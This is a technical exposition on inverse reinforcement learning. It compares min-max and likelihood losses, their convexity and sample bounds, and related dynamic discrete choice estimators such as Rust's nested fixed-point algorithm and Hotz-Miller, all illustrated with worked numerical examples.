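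∇²L(θ) = (1/β) Σₜ E[ Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ) Aₜ(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀ ]

At the minimum in the example, the total curvature is 0.082. The choice between staying and going contributes 0.012, and the turn at the junction contributes 0.070.

The curvature in a weight direction ξ is 1/β times the expected sum of the squares (ξᵀAₜ)². It is never negative, which again proves convexity for linear rewards. It is zero only if changing the weights in that direction gives no action an advantage in any situation that can occur, and such a change leaves the expert's behaviour the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove the converse, that any change with no effect on behaviour has zero curvature. Such a change must be potential shaping, apart from changes to rewards in situations that never occur. Since soft-optimal policies take every action with positive probability, the same situations can occur under all weights. The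 flat directions are therefore the same everywhere, and computing the Hessian at a single point is enough to find them all.

Suppose the example has a second feature, worth 1 each time the agent goes and −2 each time it acts at the junction. Going reaches the junction half the time, so the feature's expected total is zero whether the agent goes or stays. Both turns at the junction score −2. The feature's weight, w, therefore has no effect on behaviour. With unlimited data, the loss does not change with w, so gradient descent leaves w at its initial value.

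A finite record can make the loss slope along a direction that would otherwise be flat. Suppose that in 100 runs the expert goes 57 times and reaches the junction 34 times, a few more than expected. The second feature then totals 57 − 2 × 34 = −11, or −0.11 per run. J* does not depend on w, because the planning problem uses the true chance of one half, but the loss now contains the term 0.11w. The loss therefore decreases without limit as w falls, and gradient descent lowers w by the same amount at every step. The reported weight depends on when the program stops, even though the loss is convex and w has nothing to do with the expert's choices.

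Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remove the flat component of the weights before calculating the loss, so all weights that produce the same behaviour have the same loss. This stops the drift, but the value of w that the program returns is still set by convention.

### How much data a fit needs

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) also bound the error of the fitted weights. Let θ* be the best weights with unlimited data, θ̂ the weights fitted to n independent trajectories, and M the Hessian at θ*. With high probability,

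(θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ*) is at most of order d*/n

apart from a factor for the confidence level and a term that shrinks as 1/n². The effective dimension d* is the trace of ΣM⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the feature totals in the expert's trajectories. A bound of the same order, divided by β, applies to the divergence between the expert's path distribution and the fitted one, beyond what the best weights leave. Earlier bounds on the excess loss shrank only as 1/√n, so dividing them by ten took a hundred times as much data instead of ten times.

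The faster rate comes from the curvature of the loss. Sampling error in φ̂ changes the gradient of the loss by an amount of order 1/√n. Near a curved minimum, this moves the minimum by about the change in gradient divided by the curvature. The resulting excess loss is proportional to the square of the change in gradient, so it is of order 1/n. This argument requires that the curvature not vanish close to θ*. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the third derivatives are at most a constant times the second derivatives, so the curvature changes by no more than a factor of e within a certain distance of θ*.

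The theorem assumes a finite horizon, a reward linear in bounded features, a limit on the size of the weights, and positive curvature in every direction (after removing flat directions, if necessary). The number of trajectories must also exceed a threshold, which can be up to about T² times higher when transitions are random. The theorem does not require the expert to be soft-optimal for any reward in the class or the demonstrations to cover every state. These conditions are mild for a result of this kind, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour did no experiments, so it is unknown how well the bound describes real problems.

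The bound also weights errors by the curvature of the loss, so the fitted weights can be far from θ* in a direction where the loss hardly curves, even when the weighted error is small. Like errors on rare actions, these errors do little harm unless the researcher transfers the reward to another environment.

For a soft-optimal expert and deterministic transitions, d* equals βd, where d is the number of features. No method can improve on this rate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, even if the observer knows the expert's weights to within a tiny region, any method will have a weighted squared error of at least cβd/n for some expert in that region, with probability at least one half, once n is large enough. The constant c in their proof is only about 0.00014, so the result establishes how the error shrinks with n but not how large it is.

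Random transitions increase d* because they make the feature totals noisier. The covariance Σ is the sum of a part due to the agent's choices and a part due to the luck of the transitions. For a soft-optimal expert, the choice part equals βM and contributes βd to d*. The luck part adds to d* without helping the observer, since M depends only on choices. In the example with one feature, choices contribute 0.082 to the variance of the left-turn count and luck contributes 0.027, so d* is 1.33 instead of 1. If a coin flip that the agent cannot influence also added 0 or 1 to the feature's total in each run, d* would rise to 4.4.

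The same luck affects individual estimates. Suppose 34 of 57 attempts to go reach the junction and the expert turns left 15 times. The fitted weight is 0.04. If 23 attempts succeed and the expert turns left 10 times, it is −0.58. The expert tries to go equally often in both records and turns left at 44 and 43 percent of junctions, but the weights differ because the loss uses only the total number of left turns. The upper and lower bounds need not match in such cases, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether a practical algorithm can achieve the best possible error.

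### What convexity requires

The planning problem requires the transition probabilities, or a simulator to sample from. Errors in them bias the recovered reward. If the observer in the example believes that "go" reaches the junction 60 percent of the time instead of 50, the fitted weight is −0.55 instead of −0.25, and more demonstrations do not correct the error.

In return, knowing the transitions can make imitation more reliable. If the true reward is in the candidate class, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the fitted policy's return falls short of the expert's by at most β times the largest possible difference in causal entropy, plus twice the largest error in the estimated returns. This bound holds even if the policy does not reproduce the expert's whole path distribution. They contrast this with work on continuous actions, where the errors of some methods that ignore the transitions,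 including behavioural cloning, grow exponentially with the horizon in the worst case.

The loss is always convex in r, but its convexity in the parameters θ also depends on how r depends on θ. It is convex in θ when r is linear in θ, as when every state and action has its own parameter, but a non-linear reward can make it non-convex. If the reward for turning left in the example is w² − 1, the loss has two minima, near w = 0.87 and w = −0.87, and gradient descent started at w = 0 stays at the local maximum between them. Gleave and Toyer note that the same gradient method often works well in practice with non-linear rewards, although the argument from feature matching no longer applies.

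### Imperfect experts and a prior guess

The min-max form also works without entropy. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use it for experts who may be suboptimal, and deal with ill-posedness by adding a prior guess ĉ of the costs (negative rewards). They choose the cost vector c that minimises

α ‖c − ĉ‖² + (expert's expected cost under c) − (lowest attainable cost under c)

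The last two terms together measure how far the expert falls short of the optimum under c. This shortfall is convex in c for any transition probabilities, for the same reason as the min-max loss. For α > 0, the squared distance makes the objective strictly convex in c, so exactly one cost vector minimizes it.

Junca and Leiva avoid the inner planning problem by turning the objective into a min-max problem over costs, state values and visit frequencies, and updating all three together from sampled transitions. They use stochastic mirror descent, a form of gradient descent that can keep the frequencies non-negative and summing to one. The number of iterations they prove is sufficient for accuracy ε grows as 1/ε². When α is positive, it can also grow with the cube of the number of states and the square of the number of actions.

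They tested the method on a shop that can hold 15 items, with random demand averaging 10 per period. The expert kept too little stock, because Junca and Leiva gave it a policy that was optimal for the wrong costs. With α = 0.1, the method produced a policy that matched the optimal one except at the five highest stock levels, where it ordered one or two items. The costs were less accurate:

| | Cost per item ordered | Cost per item held | Sale price |
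|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 3 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Values for which the expert is optimal | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Prior guess | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Fitted values | 3.4 | 2.3 | 14.1 |

The fitted values stay close to the guess. The ordering cost moved towards its true value, but the holding cost moved away from its true value, towards the value that explains the expert's low stock. In a separate test with an optimal expert, the error in the fitted costs grew as Junca and Leiva made the guess less accurate.

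Junca and Leiva suggest setting α to zero when no prior guess is available, but then a cost of zero everywhere minimises the objective, which is the difficulty Ng and Russell found. When α is positive, its size determines how far to trust the expert over the guess, and Junca and Leiva describe choosing it as an open problem. The orders in their test cannot determine the choice, because a shopkeeper who misjudges a holding cost of 0.5 could place exactly the same orders as one who really pays 8.

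## Maximum likelihood: a two-step problem whose loss is not convex

The min-max loss compares totals of reward features. A more natural statistical approach is to find the reward that makes the expert's recorded actions most probable, by minimising the likelihood loss. Researchers often treat these as the same method. Gleave and Toyer present maximum causal entropy IRL as a form of maximum likelihood estimation, and *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two as equivalent for linear rewards and sufficiently long trajectories. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derived the exact difference between the two losses. With random transitions and a finite record, this difference is generally not zero and can make the likelihood loss non-convex.

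### The return decomposition

Take one recorded trajectory and a candidate reward r. Under the soft-optimal policy for r, the log-probability of the action at step t satisfies

β log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) | sₜ, aₜ ] − Vₜ(sₜ)

The expectation covers every state that the action could have led to. Reversing the signs, then adding and subtracting the soft value of the state that the agent actually reached, gives

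−β log πₜ(aₜ | sₜ) = Vₜ(sₜ) − Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − r(sₜ, aₜ) + δₜ

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁) − E[ Vₜ₊₁(s′) | sₜ, aₜ ]

The last quantity, the transition residual, is positive when the agent happened to reach a better state than expected and negative when it reached a worse one.

Now add up the steps. Each soft value appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel except the first. For a fixed starting state, this first soft value is J*(r), the highest entropy-regularised return attainable under r. What remains is J*(r) minus the total reward collected, which is the min-max loss, plus the residuals:

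β × likelihood loss = min-max loss + sum of the transition residuals

With several trajectories, each term is an average over them. If the starting state is random, one more residual accounts for the luck of the start. Hsiao-Ru Pan and Bernhard Schölkopf published the same kind of decomposition in 2024 for returns without an entropy bonus.

The full probability of a trajectory also includes its transition probabilities. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (2022) shows that these form a separate sum in the logarithm. That sum does not depend on the reward, so it does not affect the fit. The transition probabilities still affect the fit through the policy, because the agent accounts for them when it plans.

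### When the two losses agree

Under deterministic dynamics, the agent always reaches the state it expected, so every residual is zero. The two losses then differ only by the factor β, however short the record, and both are convex. They remain convex when the starting state is random. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the likelihood loss is then the min-max loss with the recorded starting states in place of the true distribution.

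Under stochastic dynamics, the residuals average to zero over unlimited data, because each one subtracts the average soft value of the next state given the current state and action. This holds for every candidate reward, even if the expert is not soft-optimal, as long as the observer has the right transition probabilities.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* defines its likelihood as an expectation over the expert's trajectories, so the equivalence it proves applies to this case. Long trajectories alone do not average out the randomness of the first few transitions, because those transitions keep most of the weight in a discounted sum however long the recording runs.

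The residuals are also zero for the myopic reward β log π, because every soft value is zero under it. Behavioural cloning, which fits a policy directly to the recorded actions, is therefore equivalent to minimising the min-max loss over myopic rewards, even with random transitions and little data.

### Why the residuals can destroy convexity

Every soft value is convex in the reward, for the same reason as J*. A residual is one soft value minus an average of others, and subtracting one convex function from another can produce almost any shape. For example, subtracting 2x² from x² gives −x², which curves downwards everywhere.

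The soft values of the states that chance could have produced appear with a minus sign. If the agent reached one of these states, that state's soft value also appears with a plus sign, and the positive part is at least as large as the negative part. If the agent did not reach it, only the negative part remains. The min-max loss also has upward curvature, which may or may not be enough to offset the negative parts.

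Ziebart's 2008 footnote only warned of non-convexity, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour constructed an example with two periods, two states x and y, two actions a and b, and β = 1. The agent starts in x. Action a always leads to y, while b leads to x or y with probability one half each. The first period has no reward. In the second, a earns θx in state x and θy in state y, and b earns nothing. The soft values in the second period are

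V(x) = log( 1 + exp(θx) ) and V(y) = log( 1 + exp(θy) )

In the first period, a is worth V(y) and b is worth ½V(x) + ½V(y). The record contains a single run, in which the agent chose b, landed in y and then chose a. Its likelihood loss is

log( 1 + exp( ½(V(y) − V(x)) ) ) + log( 1 + exp(−θy) )

The first term comes from choosing b, and the second from choosing a in y. The only residual is V(y) − ½V(x) − ½V(y), which is half the difference between the two soft values. For instance, at θx = 2 and θy = 4, V(x) is 2.127 and V(y) is 4.018, so the residual is 0.946.

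| Reward (θx, θy) | Min-max loss | Transition residual | Likelihood loss | Probability of the recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 | 27% |
| (−4, 2) | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 | 23% |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 | 19% |

In each row, the likelihood loss is the sum of the min-max loss and the residual. The likelihood loss is neither convex nor quasi-convex. Its value at the midpoint is 1.643, but convexity would require at most 1.386, the average of the other two values, and quasi-convexity would require at most 1.480, the larger of the two.

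As convexity requires, the min-max loss at the midpoint is below the average of its values at the ends, by 0.111. The residual at the midpoint is 0.368 above its own average, which more than cancels this. Almost all of the excess comes from V(x), whose graph bends upwards around θx = 0, in the middle of the range, and which the residual subtracts. The agent could have landed in x but did not, so nothing in the record offsets that term.

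Gradient descent moves θx in opposite directions on the two losses. The agent never collected θx, so its recorded total is zero, and descent on the min-max loss lowers θx to bring the predicted total down. Descent on the likelihood loss raises θx, because the agent chose b when a would have led to y for certain, and b's only possible advantage is the chance of reaching x.

### What the counterexample does not show

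The counterexample proves that the likelihood loss can fail to be quasi-convex, but it contains no false local minimum. Raising θx always lowers the loss, whatever the value of θy, so the gradient is never zero. The loss approaches zero as θy grows and θx grows even faster. No finite reward fits best, which is a failure of existence in Hadamard's sense and a separate problem from local minima.

Gradient descent can still be very slow. Starting from (−10, 0), it soon brings θy to about 1.1, where the loss is 1.386 and the slope in the direction of θx is about 0.000015. With a step size of 1, it then needs roughly 66,000 steps to bring θx up to zero, and a program that stops when the gradient is small would stop long before then.

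Restricting the reward can create a false minimum. In an example that is not from the paper, suppose the researcher assumes that θx = 3θy − 10, the line through (2, 4) and (−4, 2). This leaves one number to fit, and the reward is still a linear function of that number plus a constant. Along this line, the likelihood loss has a local minimum of about 1.386 near (−6.7, 1.1). From there it rises to about 1.643 near the midpoint in the table, then falls towards zero on the other side.

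Gradient descent with small steps from (2, 4) moves towards the better fits. From (−4, 2), it converges to the false minimum. Under that reward, x is nearly worthless and the recorded actions have a probability of 25 percent. Further along the line in the other direction, their probability approaches 100 percent. The min-max loss has one minimum on the same line, near (−0.2, 3.3). This is close to the top of the hill in the likelihood loss, so with a single run the two methods can produce very different rewards.

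An unrestricted reward would also avoid false minima. Suppose every action in every state and period has its own reward. The soft-value recursion then gives a one-to-one correspondence between tables of rewards and tables of action values. The likelihood loss is convex in the action values, because it is a sum of log-sum-exps minus a linear function of them. The correspondence is smooth in both directions, so it cannot create new stationary points, and every stationary point is a best fit even though the loss is not convex in the rewards. However, such a fit only reproduces the recorded action frequencies, as behavioural cloning would. Researchers usually restrict the reward to a few features to learn about situations with little data, and false minima are possible only under some restriction of this kind.

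Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour say it is unclear whether minimising the likelihood loss is tractable under stochastic dynamics. They too give no proof that it is hard.

### Balanced outcomes and sample size

Suppose the record in the counterexample contains a second run, in which the agent chooses b, lands in x and then chooses a. Its residual is −½(V(y) − V(x)), which cancels the residual of the first run. The likelihood loss for the two runs together equals the min-max loss, so it is convex. Its values at (2, 4) and (−4, 2) are 1.346 and 3.426, which average 2.386, and its value at the midpoint is lower, at 2.275.

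More generally, suppose there are n runs, and b leads to y in n_y of them and to x in n_x. The average residual is

( (n_y − n_x) / 2n ) × ( V(y) − V(x) )

For this environment, we can work out where the loss might curve downwards. Write LSE for the log-sum-exp of ½V(x) and ½V(y). Apart from linear terms, the loss is LSE plus a positive multiple of V(y), minus V(x) times (n_y − n_x)/2n. Only the last part can cause trouble. The slope of LSE with respect to V(x) is half the probability of b, so the loss cannot curve downwards at any reward that satisfies

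probability of b ≥ (n_y − n_x) / n

With the original single run, the right-hand side is 1, and no reward meets the condition. Suppose instead that the expert chooses b in 25 of 100 runs, landing in y 15 times and in x 10 times. The surplus of y over x is 5, so the threshold is 5 percent. The loss can curve downwards only at rewards that give b a probability below 5 percent, and these fit badly because the expert chose b in a quarter of the runs. A surplus of 5 is typical for 25 tosses of a fair coin. If the expert chose b in 2,500 of 10,000 runs, a typical surplus would be 50, and the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent.

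More data therefore make the loss convex over a wider range of rewards, though not necessarily all of them. If b has led to y in even one more run than to x, the loss still curves downward at some rewards with a very large θy and a very negative θx. A fit that starts from a reward that already predicts the expert's behaviour fairly well is unlikely to reach these rewards.

Larger problems need more data than this example suggests. Each action in each state and period has its own balance, so the relevant sample size is the number of times the expert took that action in that state and period. Ten thousand trajectories may contain only one or two examples of a rare action. Rare actions contribute little to the average loss, but the threshold above is specific to this small environment, and there is no general rule for when a dataset is large enough.

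### Statistical efficiency against tractability

The likelihood loss has a statistical advantage because it depends on the agent's choices, and luck affects it only by changing which choices the agent faces. In the junction example from the previous section, an agent that goes reaches the junction only half the time, and the true weight on left turns is −0.25. The table compares the two methods on the same lucky and unlucky records. In each record, the agent goes in 57 of 100 runs.

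| Method | 34 junctions reached, 15 left turns | 23 junctions reached, 10 left turns |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max loss | 0.04 | −0.58 |
| Likelihood loss | −0.24 | −0.27 |

The likelihood estimates are close to each other and to the truth, unlike the min-max estimates. In this example, the likelihood loss has only one minimum for each record, so gradient descent would find it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare the two methods by their effective dimensions. If the true reward is in the candidate class, the effective dimension of the likelihood loss is d, the number of features, even with random transitions. The comparable number for the min-max loss is d*/β, which was 1.33 in the junction example and 4.4 with the added coin flip. For the same accuracy, the min-max loss therefore needs about a third more runs than the likelihood loss in the original junction example, and 4.4 times as many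 with the coin flip.

This comparison relies on classical theory for very large samples. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that a bound for finite samples would show the same advantage, but they have not proved one. The curvature of the likelihood loss, unlike that of the min-max loss, depends on the recorded trajectories, so a proof would also have to control the error in the curvature.

They do prove a different guarantee for the likelihood loss, which bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the expert's path distribution and the fitted one. This squared distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that do not overlap. If the true reward is in the class, it is at most of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for random transitions and any number of trajectories, whereas their faster rate for the min-max loss requires a minimum sample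 size. If the true reward is not in the class, the bound can become infinite when the min-max bound stays finite.

The guarantee also assumes that the program has found the global minimum. In the general version of the theorem, stopping at a loss that is ε above the minimum adds 2ε to the bound. The false minimum on the line in the illustration is 1.386 above the lowest attainable loss, so stopping there would add about 2.8. That is more than the largest possible distance, so the theorem would guarantee nothing.

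*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012) compared a gradient method for maximum likelihood with other IRL methods, and maximum likelihood gave the best results on every problem studied. This suggests that non-convexity need not prevent a good fit, although success on a few problems cannot rule out false minima in others.

### Can one method have both advantages?

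Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any algorithm for stochastic dynamics is both statistically optimal and computationally tractable, even when the states and actions fit in a small table. Two papers from autumn 2026 cite their work and extend the min-max approach. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, including Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, fit one reward to demonstrations from several environments. Their algorithm uses the curvature of the min-max loss to choose the environment in which to observe the expert next. On sets of 100 random mazes, one version performed as well with 20 demonstrations as the program did with 100 when it cycled through the mazes.

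Villin and colleagues also remove the flat component of the reward in each environment, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do for a single environment, but luck still affects the directions that the data identify. Their effective dimension, like the earlier one, is lowest when the dynamics are deterministic.

In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study imitation when the transition probabilities are unknown. They penalise large rewards and policies that differ greatly from a reference policy. Their error, measured on the penalised min-max objective, has one term proportional to 1/N and another proportional to 1/K, where N is the number of expert trajectories and K is the number of episodes in which the learner tries out its own policy. The result therefore does not show how well the method recovers the expert's reward.

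A standard device in statistics suggests a partial answer to the open question. First minimise the min-max loss, which is convex for linear rewards, to get an estimate θ̂. Then take one step towards a better likelihood:

θ_new = θ̂ − H(θ̂)⁻¹ ∇(average sum of the residuals at θ̂)

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of the min-max loss. The gradient of that loss is zero at θ̂, so the gradient of the likelihood loss there comes entirely from the residuals, and the step corrects only for luck.

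In the first junction record, the agent reached the junction 34 times and missed it 23 times, so the residuals sum to 5.5 times the junction's soft value. The slope of this sum at θ̂ = 0.04 is 2.8, and the curvature of the min-max loss over 100 runs is 8.9. The step moves the estimate from 0.04 to −0.27 in this record and from −0.58 to −0.30 in the second. Both results are close to the likelihood estimates, and neither required minimising a non-convex loss.

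Classical theory shows that if the first estimate has an error of order 1/√n and the true reward is in the class, one such step reduces the error to that of maximum likelihood, apart from terms that become negligible as n grows. The theory does not give the sample size needed for this to be accurate. With a single run, as in the counterexample, the first estimate may be so far off that the step makes it worse.

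## Dynamic discrete choice: bus engines and the estimation of future values

Economists were minimising the likelihood loss two decades before machine-learning researchers began using the soft-optimal expert. The economists call their models dynamic discrete choice because a person repeatedly picks one of a few actions, and each choice affects what they face later. Their methods differ mainly in how they obtain the future values, which depend on the unknown reward and the random transitions.

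### Harold Zurcher's buses

In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each bus came in once a month, and Zurcher chose between ordinary maintenance and a new engine. The state is the engine's mileage, which grows by a random amount each month and returns to zero after a replacement. Rust wanted to infer how much a replacement cost and how quickly running costs rose with mileage. He conceded that the problem was of narrow interest, but it was simple enough to illustrate a new method.

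If costs depended only on mileage and Zurcher minimised them exactly, he would replace every engine at the same mileage. Shum points out in *Lecture notes* that this model cannot explain why Zurcher would replace the engine in only one of two buses with 20,000 miles. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also saw things the records leave out, such as an odd noise from an engine. Rust modelled these as private shocks, random additions to the reward of each action.

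Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, by comparing a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 with one of 0. He rejected the short-sighted model, although the p-value for his preferred specification was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2023) resolved some discrepancies in the data and replicated all 12 estimates and six tests. The estimates changed modestly, and the p-values hardly changed.

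### Private shocks produce the soft-optimal policy

Suppose the shocks ε(a) are independent Gumbel variables with mean zero and scale 1. Zurcher picks the action with the largest total Q(s, a) + ε(a). The total for action a is a Gumbel variable with location νₐ = Q(s, a) − 0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant, so it is below x with probability exp(−exp(−(x − νₐ))).

Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every total is below x:

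exp( −S exp(−x) ), where S = Σₐ exp(νₐ)

This is another Gumbel distribution, with location log S. Its mean is log S + 0.577, which equals log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)), the soft value. To find the probability that action a wins, multiply the density of its total at x by the chance that all the others are below x, then integrate:

∫ exp(νₐ − x) exp( −S exp(−x) ) dx = exp(νₐ)/S = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′))

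This is the soft-optimal policy with β = 1. Shocks with scale β give the soft-optimal policy for other values of β. The average value of the next state is also the same in both models, so the recursion for Q is too. Kang concludes that the two models predict the same distribution of records, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

The models interpret the randomness differently. In the economists' version, Zurcher's choice is strictly optimal given what he sees. An action that he takes 10 percent of the time comes with an average shock of −log 0.1, or 2.3, because he takes it only when the shocks make it the best choice. The average shock over all the actions he takes is the entropy of the policy. Rawat and Rust explain that the entropy bonus is then the part of the reward that the observer cannot see, so Zurcher need not value randomness for its own sake. They also call it restrictive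 to assume that the shocks are independent over time. For example, an engine that makes an odd noise this month will probably make it next month too.

### The nested fixed-point algorithm

Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm fits the costs by searching over them and solving the manager's planning problem for each trial value:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the recorded mileages.
2. Choose trial values for the costs.
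3. In an inner loop, solve the soft-value recursion for those costs.
4. Calculate the likelihood loss of the recorded decisions and its gradient.
5. In an outer loop, adjust the costs to lower the loss and return to step 3.

A constructed example with two engine states, new and worn, shows how this works. Keeping a new engine costs nothing, but the engine becomes worn with probability one half. Keeping a worn engine costs c, and it stays worn. Replacing either engine costs R and provides a new one for the next period. Let γ = 0.9, let the shocks have scale 1, and write D for the soft value of a new engine minus that of a worn one. The log-odds of keeping the engine are R − 0.45D if it is new and R − c − 0.9D if it is worn. Replacement has the same value in both states, so

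D = log( 1 + exp(R − 0.45D) ) − log( 1 + exp(R − c − 0.9D) )

For trial costs R = 4 and c = 1, the inner loop starts with D = 0 on the right-hand side and gets 0.97. Substituting repeatedly gives 1.35, 1.49, 1.53 and eventually 1.55. At that value, the manager replaces 3.55 percent of new engines and 16.7 percent of worn ones in each period. The outer loop compares these shares with those in the record.

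The inner loop always reaches the same solution, but it may be slow, because each round is only guaranteed to shrink the error to γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.9999, reducing the error tenfold can take about 23,000 rounds. Newton's method needs far fewer, but each step solves a linear system with one equation per state. The software in Rust's *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* uses both methods.

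The outer search has no such guarantee, because the likelihood loss can be non-convex when transitions are random. The two-state example has no false minimum, since each pair of costs corresponds to exactly one pair of replacement shares. This argument does not extend to Rust's model, which has many more mileage levels than cost parameters. Researchers guard against local optima by starting the search from several points. The slides *Constrained Optimization Approaches to Estimation of Structural Models* describe a simulation study that used five starting points for each of 250 datasets.

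*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025) nevertheless lists the algorithm as globally optimal. Its first version, *Gradients can train reward models*, limited this claim to linear rewards. Even the narrower claim is too strong if it is about the search, because the false minimum in the previous section arose with a reward that was linear in one parameter. Su and Judd's method instead treats the soft values as extra unknowns and the recursion as a constraint, but it maximises the same likelihood, so it doesn't remove the difficulty.

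In the two-state example, a manager with γ = 0, R = 3.30 and c = 1.70 would replace the same shares of new and worn engines as the forward-looking manager, so the two shares cannot determine both costs and the discount factor. Rust could test the discount factor, and so whether the manager looked ahead, only because he assumed that a few parameters describe the costs at every mileage.

The distinction matters for predictions. If every new engine became worn after one period, the forward-looking manager would replace only 10 percent of worn engines, because the replacements would soon be worn too. The short-sighted manager would still replace 16.7 percent.

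### Hotz and Miller: estimating the policy first

In 1993, Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid the inner loop, using the fact that choices already reveal differences in value. In the two-state example, replacement leads to the same future from either state. If the manager replaces worn engines more often, this can only be because a worn engine is worth less to keep:

D = log( replacement share for worn engines / replacement share for new engines )

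With replacement shares of 16.7 percent for worn engines and 3.55 percent for new ones, D is 1.55, which matches the value the inner loop found by repeated substitution. The log-odds of keeping an engine are 3.30 when it is new and 1.60 when it is worn. The costs are therefore R = 3.30 + 0.45D = 4 and c = R − 1.60 − 0.9D = 1.

For larger problems, Rawat and Rust describe the general version for rewards that are weighted sums of features. The researcher first estimates the choice probabilities and the transition probabilities. Together these determine how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect after any action, and how much entropy bonus. The action values are then

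Q(s, a) = θᵀF(s, a) + E(s, a)

where F holds the expected discounted feature totals and E the expected future entropy bonus. Both come from linear equations that the researcher solves once, before fitting θ.

This also makes the fitting problem convex for any transition probabilities. The likelihood loss is convex in the action values Q, and each Q is linear in θ plus a constant because F and E stay fixed during the fit. The full likelihood loss lacks this property because it uses a future policy recalculated for every θ.

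In exchange, the researcher must estimate choice probabilities in every state the agent might reach, including for rare actions. Suppose the record contains 100 periods with a new engine. The manager replaces the engine in 3.55 of them on average, but two or five replacements would not be unusual. With the replacement share for worn engines held at 16.7 percent, the estimate of D would be 2.1 with two replacements and 1.2 with five. Every method has this problem when there are only two engine states. When there are many mileage levels, the nested algorithm uses the cost function to share information between them, whereas a simple first stage estimates each level separately. Rawat and Rust therefore describe the two-step estimator as less efficient.

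To remedy this, Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) repeat the second step. They use the fitted costs to calculate a new policy, fit the costs again, and continue until neither changes. If this converges, the estimate is as statistically efficient as the nested algorithm's. For linear rewards, each round solves a convex problem, but the sequence can only converge to a stationary point of the original likelihood, which may not be the global maximum.

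### The cost of squaring a random transition

All these methods become impractical when there are too many states. Ten variables with 20 possible values each already produce about 10¹³ states. Researchers then represent Q by a function with adjustable parameters, such as a neural network, and penalise it for violating the recursion. The violation in one state-action pair is the Bellman error:

r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] − Q(s, a)

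Calculating it requires the transition probabilities. A record usually shows only one next state for each decision, and using that state's value in place of the average gives the temporal-difference error:

r(s, a) + γ V(s′) − Q(s, a)

The temporal-difference error is the Bellman error plus γ times the transition residual. On average the residual is zero, so one observed transition gives an unbiased estimate of the Bellman error. Squaring spoils this, because the mean of a square is the square of the mean plus the variance:

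E[ (temporal-difference error)² ] = (Bellman error)² + γ² Var( V(s′) | s, a )

Suppose the next state is worth 0 or 10 with equal probability, γ is 0.9 and the immediate reward is 0. The correct Q is 4.5, which gives a Bellman error of zero. The temporal-difference error is either −4.5 or 4.5, so its square is 20.25 either way. Recording more transitions does not reduce this excess.

The excess biases the estimates because it depends on the values that the program is fitting. A constant excess would leave the minimum of the loss unchanged. Let x be the value of the better next state, and suppose the rest of the loss is (x − 10)², which is smallest at the correct value, 10. Adding the excess, 0.81x²/4, moves the minimum to about 8.3. The program understates the difference between the better and worse next states because a smaller difference makes the next state's value vary less, which reduces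 the excess.

Two independent next states for the same decision would solve the problem, since the product of their errors has the right average. Ordinary records rarely contain the second sample, so researchers call this the double-sampling problem. Another solution is to avoid squaring the error. Rawat and Rust describe an estimator by Adusumilli and Eckardt that multiplies the temporal-difference error by known features and sets the average product to zero. For a fixed policy and values that are linear in the features, this gives linear equations in which the randomness in the next state averages out. The estimator then uses the results in Hotz and Miller's second step, without estimating the transition probabilities.

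### A correction learned from the data

Kang and colleagues keep the square and subtract the excess. They assume a soft-optimal expert and one anchor action with a known reward in each state. Their method fits Q first and calculates the reward afterwards. With unlimited data, the loss is the average of

−log π_Q(a | s) + 1(a is the anchor) × (Bellman error)²

where π_Q is the soft-optimal policy for the action values Q. The first term determines the differences between action values within a state. The second applies only to the anchor, where the reward is known, and determines their level. Together they have the true Q as their only solution in the states that the expert visits.

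To estimate the squared Bellman error without the transition probabilities, Kang and colleagues introduce a second function ζ(s, a), which predicts the value of the next state:

(Bellman error)² = E[ (temporal-difference error)² ] − γ² min over ζ of E[ (V(s′) − ζ)² ]

The best prediction is the average next value, and its mean squared error is the variance. In the example above, ζ = 5 gives a correction of 0.81 × 25 = 20.25, which cancels the excess. An inaccurate ζ makes the correction too large. With ζ = 4, the result would be −0.81, although a squared error cannot be negative.

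Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between two updates. It first holds Q fixed and moves ζ(s, a) towards the values of the recorded next states. Then it holds ζ fixed and takes a gradient step in Q to lower the corrected loss. The first update raises this loss and the second lowers it, so the algorithm is solving a min-max problem. After the last update, it estimates the reward as Q(s, a) − γζ(s, a).

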